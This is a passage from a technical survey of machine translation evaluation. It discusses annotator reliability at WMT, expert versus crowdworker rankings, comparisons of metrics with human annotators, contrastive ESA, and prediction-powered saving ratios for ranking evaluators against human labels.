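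Random error doesn't systematically change the order of evaluators on a given task, because the factor $\sqrt{R}$ is the same for all of them. It does shrink the gaps between their correlations. When $R$ is 0.50, true correlations of 0.60 and 0.50 become 0.42 and 0.35. $R$ can also differ a lot between tasks. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* that annotators agree much less with each other on languages with few resources. An evaluator's low correlation on such a language may therefore be partly due to disagreement among the annotators. Comparisons between kinds of text have the same problem. For *Who Watches the Watchmen?*, Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues collected 18,800 error annotations from multiple annotators because earlier studies of unfamiliar domains had often changed the annotators or the translation systems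 along with the domain.

If two annotators are equally reliable and make independent errors, their scores correlate at $R$. A second annotation therefore gives an estimate of $R$, and dividing the measured correlation by $\sqrt{R}$ corrects for the attenuation. But this correction only works for random errors. Annotators who share a mistaken preference agree with each other, so their scores look reliable, and an evaluator without that preference agrees with them less.

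### Experts and crowdworkers

Freitag and colleagues found signs of such a preference in WMT's data when they rescored news translations from the 2020 contest for their 2021 study of MQM. Each language pair had ten sets of translations. Humans produced three of the English–German sets and two of the Chinese–English sets. WMT's original scores came from crowdworkers for Chinese–English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English–German, with fewer than one usable rating per segment on average. For the new MQM scores, six professional translators in each language pair supplied three ratings per segment. Separate groups of professionals and crowdworkers also rated the translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

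The table shows how each group ranked five of the ten English–German sets.

| Translation | WMT's original scores | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| OPPO | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Human P is a reference translation that linguists paraphrased as freely as they could. WMT's annotators ranked it last, but both groups of professionals ranked it above every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate.

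Over all ten English–German sets, WMT's ranking agrees with the MQM ranking on 29 of 45 pairs. On Chinese–English it agrees on 18 of 36, no better than chance, and it places last a human translation that the experts ranked second. The professionals' simple ratings agree with MQM on 44 of the 45 English–German pairs, even though no translator did both the simple ratings and the MQM annotation. The annotators' expertise therefore seems to have mattered more than the protocol for ranking systems. On single segments the two groups of professionals agreed much less, with a Kendall's $\tau$ of about 0.5.

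The choice of human scores also changed the results for the evaluators. These are averages over the evaluators submitted in 2020, without the human translations:

| Agreement statistic | English–German, WMT scores | English–German, MQM | Chinese–English, WMT scores | Chinese–English, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems, Pearson's $r$ | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Systems, Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
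| Segments, Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.30 |

Less noise in the MQM scores would explain higher correlations. But the ranking of the evaluators also changed completely. Random error alone shouldn't cause that, although we would expect some reshuffling with only seven or eight machine systems. At the system level, nearly all the evaluators agreed with the experts better than WMT's human scores did.

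Even so, the evaluators fall short of experts. When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations, the system-level $\tau$ with MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12 on English–German and from 0.44 to 0.16 on Chinese–English. The evaluators largely failed to identify the best translations in the set.

The experts also differed in strictness. On Chinese–English, the strictest rater gave an average penalty of 6.27 points and the most lenient 3.50, a larger gap than that between the best and worst of the ten sets of translations (3.43 and 5.85). This had little effect on the ranking because each rater scored all ten translations of the same documents. Even so, Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable ranking, with an expected $\tau$ of 0.9 against the full data, takes about 950 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English.

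### Two annotations per translation at WMT25

At WMT25, two annotators independently scored every translation sent for ESA annotation. The second set of scores arrived too late for a full analysis, so Lavie and colleagues based the official ranking on the first and listed results for the second separately. The official ranks on those language pairs therefore depend on one person's score per translation. The significance tests account for random errors in those scores, but not for preferences that a second group of annotators might not share.

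Lavie and colleagues tested the second annotator alongside the automatic evaluators on identifying catastrophic translations, as defined by the first annotator's scores. The table gives F1 in percent for translations from English. The middle row shows the best evaluator's score for each language, which slightly overstates how well the evaluators do.

| | Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian | Estonian | Icelandic | Russian |
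|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 24 | 46 | 13 |
| Best evaluator | 84 | 67 | 74 | 23 | 54 | 16 |
| Source-only sentinel | 76 | 18 | 8 | 14 | 26 | 13 |

In Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian, where output in the wrong language or script was common, the second annotator predicted the first annotator's scores clearly better than any automatic evaluator did. In Russian, the second annotator did no better than a sentinel evaluator that doesn't use the translation. The first annotator's very low scores in Russian were hardly reproducible, so an evaluator's failure to predict them is weak evidence against it.

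Annotators also disagree about where the errors are. Almaghout and colleagues report that the best evaluators at WMT25 reached an F1 of only 9–13% at marking the erroneous characters, but human annotators reached only 47%. They also found that professionals agreed even less on which segments in the WMT23 MQM data had no errors, with an F1 of 10%. Those segments are long, and one annotator often accepts what another marks as a minor error. If the labels in WMT26's new task of finding error-free segments are as unstable, even an excellent evaluator will score badly on it.

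### Annotators as entrants in the contest

An evaluator's agreement with human judgments is easier to interpret when a human's agreement is measured in the same way. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, did this for seven WMT test sets from 2020 to 2024. They took WMT's official MQM scores as the standard and ranked the automatic evaluators together with other human scores for the same translations. The rankings used SPA and tie-calibrated accuracy, with the usual significance clusters.

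WMT usually divides a test set among several annotators, so the same person may have contributed to both the standard and a competing set of judgments, which would inflate human agreement. Proietti and colleagues therefore kept only segments for which they could split the annotators into groups with no shared members. This left 145 to 1,065 segments per test set.

| Test set | Entrant | Systems: SPA | Rank | Segments: tie-calibrated accuracy | Rank |
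|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 English–German | MQM annotators | 0.965 | 1 | 0.589 | 1 |
| 2020 English–German | BLEURT-20 | 0.855 | 2 | 0.517 | 3 |
| 2022 English–German | MQM annotators | 0.945 | 1 | 0.556 | 6 |
| 2022 English–German | MetricX-23-QE-XXL | 0.949 | 1 | 0.576 | 3 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | MQM annotators | 0.952 | 1 | 0.529 | 2 |
| 2023 Chinese–English | XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.912 | 2 | 0.546 | 1 |
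| 2024 English–Spanish | ESA annotators | 0.801 | 2 | 0.638 | 8 |
| 2024 English–Spanish | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.861 | 1 | 0.672 | 4 |

Annotators using MQM were consistently near the top only in 2020. In later years they usually shared the first cluster at the system level but often ranked below several evaluators at the segment level. Annotators using simpler protocols did worse. On Chinese–English in 2023, a set of DA-style ratings ranked fourth at the system level and 22nd at the segment level. The overall results were similar when Proietti and colleagues used other human scores as the standard.

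They advise against calling this human parity. Tie-calibrated accuracy favours continuous scores, and people give whole numbers. Some of the human scores may also be poor. On English–German in 2023, most of the human entrants shared a system-level cluster with BLEU, though that test set also had the fewest segments. The tests may also be too easy. A sentinel given only the translation matched the ESA annotators at system level and beat them at segment level, so the translations may have differed mainly in fluency.

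Almaghout and colleagues got a result more favourable to the humans on the WMT23 data. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which compares the scores themselves and not just their order:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. They replaced one annotator at a time with a prompted language model. Agreement fell significantly for all four models on English–German and for three on Chinese–English, where Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the humans. None of these models was among the leaders at WMT26, so newer ones might do better. But even the humans stayed well below 0.667, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions.

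### When an evaluator outranks an annotator

An evaluator can correlate with an annotator more strongly than a second annotator does, so the agreement between two annotators is not the upper limit it is often taken to be. By the attenuation formula, when two annotators correlate at 0.50 ($R = 0.50$), a perfect evaluator correlates with either of them at 0.71. An evaluator overtakes the second annotator once its correlation with true quality exceeds 0.71, which is a single annotator's own correlation with true quality. If all errors are random, an evaluator that outranks an annotator is more accurate than one noisy person but may still have plenty of room to improve.

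Human raters' errors aren't all random, so an evaluator can agree more closely with the raters who set the standard by learning their habits. Proietti and colleagues mention a 2024 evaluator that reached exceptionally high agreement because its developers had tuned it to the individual raters. An evaluator trained on earlier MQM scores may likewise outrank an ESA annotator because it has learned what MQM scores look like.

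This makes the top of the ranking hard to interpret. Noise in the human scores shrinks the gaps between strong evaluators, so a significance test may fail to separate them. Collecting more segments can make the gaps significant, but it won't show whether the winner judges translations better or just imitates these annotators better. Proietti and colleagues suggest using harder texts, better annotation and several annotations per translation, so that the human standard is closer to a consensus.

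*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) averaged three ESA annotations per segment. The averaged scores varied less and the ranking of systems changed slightly, but the number of significance clusters stayed the same.

### Contrastive ESA at WMT26

WMT26 instead moved to contrastive ESA, which shows three translations side by side. Annotators score each one in steps of 5 points, with a written description for each part of the scale. Zouhar and colleagues had tested the protocol on 97 English–Japanese segments, each with ten translations (nine by machines and one by a human). The table compares different numbers of translations per screen. Stability is the average Kendall's $\tau$ between the ranking from a random subset of the data and the ranking from all of it.

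| Translations per screen | Seconds per segment | Gap between two annotators | Gap between one annotator's two scores | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 0.802 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 0.786 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 0.813 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 0.797 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend three translations per screen because annotators worked fastest and disagreed least with three. This clearly saves time, but it is doubtful that it makes the judgments more reliable. Reliability depends on the spread of quality as well as on the error, and the systems' average scores also moved closer together, from a range of 58.0 to 80.4 with one translation per screen to a range of 64.5 to 83.2 with three. That range shrank by 17%, about as much as the gap between annotators (15%). Annotators also marked fewer errors with three translations (1.5 per segment, against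 1.9 with one), so they may have read less closely.

Showing translations together could also make the score of one depend on the others. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation's score fell by about half a point on average when a stronger one was on the same screen. This effect is smaller than most differences between systems, and choosing the translations shown together at random spreads it evenly.

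The human scores that WMT released in 2026 cover many items but include few repeat annotations. Kanojia and colleagues count 102,060 annotated items from 383 annotators, none of whom supplied more than 3.8% of the total. Only 19.2% of the translations in their analysis have more than one annotation, whereas every ESA translation at WMT25 had two. The human ranking is also uncertain. When Kanojia and colleagues resampled the segments, their own entry, 13th of 44 systems, ranked between 11th and 15th in 95% of the resamples.

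Rating each translation once is still a sensible use of a fixed budget. Suppose $R$ is 0.50, two evaluators' true correlations differ by 0.10, and the budget covers 2,000 ratings. Rating 2,000 translations once shrinks the gap to 0.071. The standard error of a correlation over 2,000 translations is very roughly $1/\sqrt{2000}$, or 0.022, so the gap is 3.2 standard errors. Rating 1,000 translations twice leaves a larger gap of 0.082, but the standard error rises to 0.032, so the gap is only 2.6 standard errors. Similarly, Freitag and colleagues found that spreading 900 ratings over more documents made system scores more accurate.

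Some repetition is necessary to estimate $R$. The repeated fifth of the WMT26 data may be enough in the language pairs where it isn't spread too thinly. Publishing $R$ for each pair next to the evaluators' results would show where low agreement is due to the evaluators and where it is due to the annotators.

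## Could evaluators be ranked by the human work they save instead?

All the statistics so far measure how well an evaluator's scores match human scores, as if the evaluator were going to replace the annotators. In August 2026, Gao and colleagues proposed ranking evaluators by how many human scores each one makes unnecessary, assuming that people will continue to score some of the outputs. An evaluator biased towards particular systems can still rank well, because the remaining human scores correct the bias.

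### Correcting an evaluator with human scores

The correction comes from prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. It combines a few measurements that are hard to collect with many predictions that are easy to produce. In a comparison of two translation systems, the measurement is the difference between their human scores on some inputs, and the prediction is the difference between their evaluator scores.

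Suppose that humans have scored both systems on $L$ inputs, and that the evaluator has scored both on those inputs and on $U$ others. The estimate of the true human difference is

$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{d}_L + \lambda\,(\bar{f}_U - \bar{f}_L)$$

Here $\bar{d}_L$ is the average human difference, $\bar{f}_L$ is the average evaluator difference on the same inputs, and $\bar{f}_U$ is the average evaluator difference on the other inputs. The weight $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction and converts between the two scales.

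For example, human raters score system A 2 points higher than system B on 100 inputs, and the evaluator scores A 6 points higher on the same inputs. On 900 other inputs, the evaluator scores A only 5 points higher, so A's lead on the first 100 is probably inflated by chance. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the estimate of A's lead in human scores falls from 2 points to 1.5.

If the evaluator overrated A by another 4 points on every input, both of its averages would rise by 4 and the estimate would stay at 1.5. More generally, if the human-scored inputs are a random sample, $\bar{f}_L$ and $\bar{f}_U$ have the same expected value, however biased the evaluator is. The correction is then zero on average, so $\hat{\delta}$ is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$.

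The sample has to be random. At WMT25, annotators scored only the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most. An evaluator's average difference on those inputs may not match its average on the rest, and the formula would then give a biased estimate for the whole test set.

### The saving ratio

The correction makes the estimate more precise if the evaluator's differences rise and fall with the human ones. Let $d$ and $f$ be the human and evaluator differences on a single input. The variance of the estimate is

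$$\text{Var}(\hat{\delta}) = \frac{\text{Var}(d)}{L} - \frac{2\lambda}{L}\,\text{Cov}(d,f) + \lambda^2\left(\frac{1}{L}+\frac{1}{U}\right)\text{Var}(f)$$

The value of $\lambda$ that minimises it is

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(d,f)}{(1+L/U)\,\text{Var}(f)}$$

Substituting this value gives

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\delta}) = \frac{\text{Var}(d)}{L}\left(1 - \frac{U}{L+U}\,\rho^2\right)$$

where $\rho$ is Pearson's correlation between $d$ and $f$ over inputs. With human scores alone, the variance would be $\text{Var}(d)/L$. If $U$ is much larger than $L$, the evaluator therefore reduces the variance by a share of about $\rho^2$. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of human-scored inputs, the same share of those inputs can be left out without losing precision.

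A correlation of 0.6 saves 36% of the annotations, so 64 human-scored inputs are as informative as 100 would be without the evaluator. The saving is smaller if there are few inputs that only the evaluator has scored. With 100 human-scored inputs and 800 scored only by the evaluator, it is 32%.

Gao and colleagues average $\rho^2$ over all pairs of systems and call the result the Prediction-Powered Saving Ratio. In the notation of the two score matrices, it is

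$$\binom{N}{2}^{-1} \sum_{i<k} \text{Corr}\left(\{(x_i^j - x_k^j,\; z_i^j - z_k^j)\}_{j=1}^{L}\right)^2$$

Two earlier papers had used similar quantities. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) used an equivalent correction to evaluate single systems. In one summarization test, the correction made 100 human judgments worth about 106. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) defined a saving ratio for estimating how often one chatbot beats another. Existing judges saved up to 12.2% of the human annotations, and judges fine-tuned on human votes saved up to 24.8%. Gao and colleagues extended the idea to differences in score between systems and used it to rank evaluators.

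### Results on six WMT datasets

Gao and colleagues first checked the correction on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 without, and compared the estimates with the difference in human scores over the full dataset. When they used only GEMBA's scores, their 95% confidence intervals contained that difference 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human scores alone.

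The savings were modest, even for the best evaluators:

| Dataset | Best evaluator | Its saving ratio | BLEU's saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT22 English–German | MetricX XL, trained on MQM | 0.155 | 0.013 |
| WMT22 English–Russian | MetricX XXL, trained on MQM | 0.135 | 0.014 |
| WMT22 Chinese–English | COMET-22 | 0.093 | 0.005 |
| WMT23 English–Chinese | CometKiwi | 0.186 | 0.003 |
| WMT23 Japanese–English | CometKiwi-XXL | 0.101 | 0.016 |
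| WMT24 Czech–Ukrainian | MetricX-24 | 0.124 | 0.043 |

A team that would otherwise need 1,000 human-scored inputs on English–German would need about 845 with the best evaluator and 987 with BLEU. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises researchers to aim for a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which makes the human sample worth about one and a half times its size, but all of these evaluators fall well below 0.4.

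Noise in the human scores is partly responsible, since even a perfect evaluator has a saving ratio of only $R$, the reliability of the human differences. In the earlier example of outputs for the same input, $R$ was 0.22, so a perfect evaluator would save only 22% of the annotations. This limit is real, because we can check that an evaluator is unbiased only against the noisy human scores.

The evaluators also predict differences between systems less well than they predict scores. Their average correlation with the human scores of a single system was between 0.27 and 0.43, depending on the dataset, but with human differences it was only 0.17 to 0.25. Much of the gap is probably because recognising hard inputs helps to predict scores but not differences. Comparing systems on the same inputs is still better. On English–German, using different inputs for each system would more than double the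 variance, with or without an evaluator.

To check that the saving ratio reflects real savings, Gao and colleagues counted the human-scored inputs needed to detect each difference between systems with 80% probability. Across evaluators, the total number saved correlated with the ratio at 0.86 to 0.99. The match isn't exact, partly because an obvious difference needs few human scores anyway, so there are few to save.

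### How well the ratio separates evaluators

On WMT22 English–German, the saving ratio separated 412 of the 465 pairs of evaluators, while system-level Pearson's $r$ separated 355 and SPA 306. It also separated more pairs than any other system-level statistic on the other five datasets. The largest gain was on Japanese–English, where it separated 500 of 595 pairs, compared with 389 for Pearson's $r$.

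The saving ratio also gave more stable rankings of evaluators than the other system-level statistics. Gao and colleagues compared the rankings on random subsets of 100 to 1,000 inputs with the rankings on all inputs, and the saving ratio's rankings changed least at every subset size.

But ordinary segment-level statistics do as well as the saving ratio or better. Pearson's $r$ grouped by input separated more pairs than the saving ratio on all six datasets, including 421 pairs on English–German. Pooled correlations and pairwise difference Pearson (PDP) often gave slightly more stable rankings. The saving ratio's advantage over SPA therefore seems to come from using the scores of single inputs, which any segment-level statistic does, so it is weak evidence for the saving ratio in particular.

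### A system-level purpose with segment-level data

The saving ratio also orders the evaluators much as segment-level statistics do. These are the ranks of some of the 31 evaluators on WMT22 English–German:

| Evaluator | SPA | PDP | Saving ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-20 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| MetricX XXL, trained on DA | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| MetricX XL, trained on MQM | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| COMET-22 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
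| YiSi-1 | 9 | 18 | 18 |

The saving ratio is designed for comparing systems, but it ignores the average difference between a given pair, which determines which system the evaluator prefers. It does so because a correlation subtracts the average from each set of numbers. The ratio therefore depends only on how the difference varies from input to input, which system-level statistics such as pairwise accuracy average away.

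System-level agreement and the saving ratio can rank evaluators in opposite orders. In the earlier worked example with three systems and four inputs, evaluator X ordered all three pairs of systems correctly but has a saving ratio of 0.01, while evaluator Y ordered all three pairs wrongly and has a saving ratio of 0.94. Y's scores would be very useful alongside some human scores, which would correct its average, but harmful without them.

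Squaring the correlation also discards its sign. An evaluator with a correlation of −0.6 saves as much human work as one with 0.6, because $\lambda$ becomes negative and reverses its scores. On English–German, the evaluator REUSE had a system-level Pearson correlation of −0.65 but a small positive saving ratio (0.008). Gao and colleagues therefore warn against reading the ratio as a measure of agreement and don't propose it as a replacement for the other statistics.

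### Conditions on the savings

The method requires human scores for every new comparison. To use it, Tencent's team would have needed annotators for all 1,056 of its language directions. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), which applies the same approach to rankings of language models, includes a theorem on the need for continued human sampling, which a good judge can reduce but not eliminate.

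Very small human samples are also a problem, because $\lambda$ and the variances have to be estimated from them. In a simulation with 20 human-scored inputs and two equally good systems, the standard test gave a false positive up to 12.3% of the time, although its threshold was 5%. The rate stayed close to 5% with a permutation test that Gao and colleagues developed for this purpose.

The ratio is also unreliable in small samples, since a squared correlation can't be negative. With 100 inputs, an evaluator whose scores are unrelated to quality would average about 0.01. That is nearly BLEU's figure on English–German, which comes from 1,315 inputs.

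The significance tests behind the count of 412 pairs used PERM-INPUTS, so they don't show that one evaluator would save more than another on new systems. The corrected estimate for a new pair of systems would still be unbiased, because it uses human scores for that pair, but the saving could be much smaller than the ratio suggests.

### At most half the labels

Better evaluators would save more human work, but the saving is limited when the evaluator is no better than the system it judges. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved this for answers that are either right or wrong, where the aim is to estimate one system's share of right answers. The possible saving again depends on a squared correlation, here between the evaluator's labels and the true ones. If the evaluator's labels are correct at least half the time, but no more often than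 the system's answers, the squared correlation is at most 0.5, so the evaluator can save at most half of the human labels, however many answers it labels. Dorner and colleagues also proved that no other unbiased method using the same randomly sampled labels can save more.

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and the judge mislabels 10 of the answers. The correlation between the judge's labels and the correct ones is highest when the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers and also 10 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and the squared correlation is 0.44.

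A high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge saves any human work. A judge that accepts 90% of this model's answers at random agrees with the true labels 82% of the time and gives the right overall score on average, but it saves no work because its labels don't correlate with the true ones.

Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, in which experts compare chatbots' answers. With right-or-wrong labels, savings exceeded one half only when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge express uncertainty helped a little. When Llama 3.1 405B gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, the saving was slightly above one half for Llama 3 70B but still below one half for the stronger Claude 3.5.

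The proof doesn't directly cover Gao and colleagues' comparisons, because translation scores aren't binary and the aim is to estimate a difference between two systems. Even if it did, the highest saving ratio on the WMT data (0.186) is far below 0.5, so the limit doesn't explain why those evaluators didn't save more.

The limit also doesn't apply if judging is much easier than doing the task. If a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the human labels can be worth up to eight times as many labels, compared with twice as many when the judge and the model make the same number of mistakes. A specialised evaluator trained on plenty of human scores might be this accurate relative to the model, and so might a strong model judging the cheaper models that many applications use.
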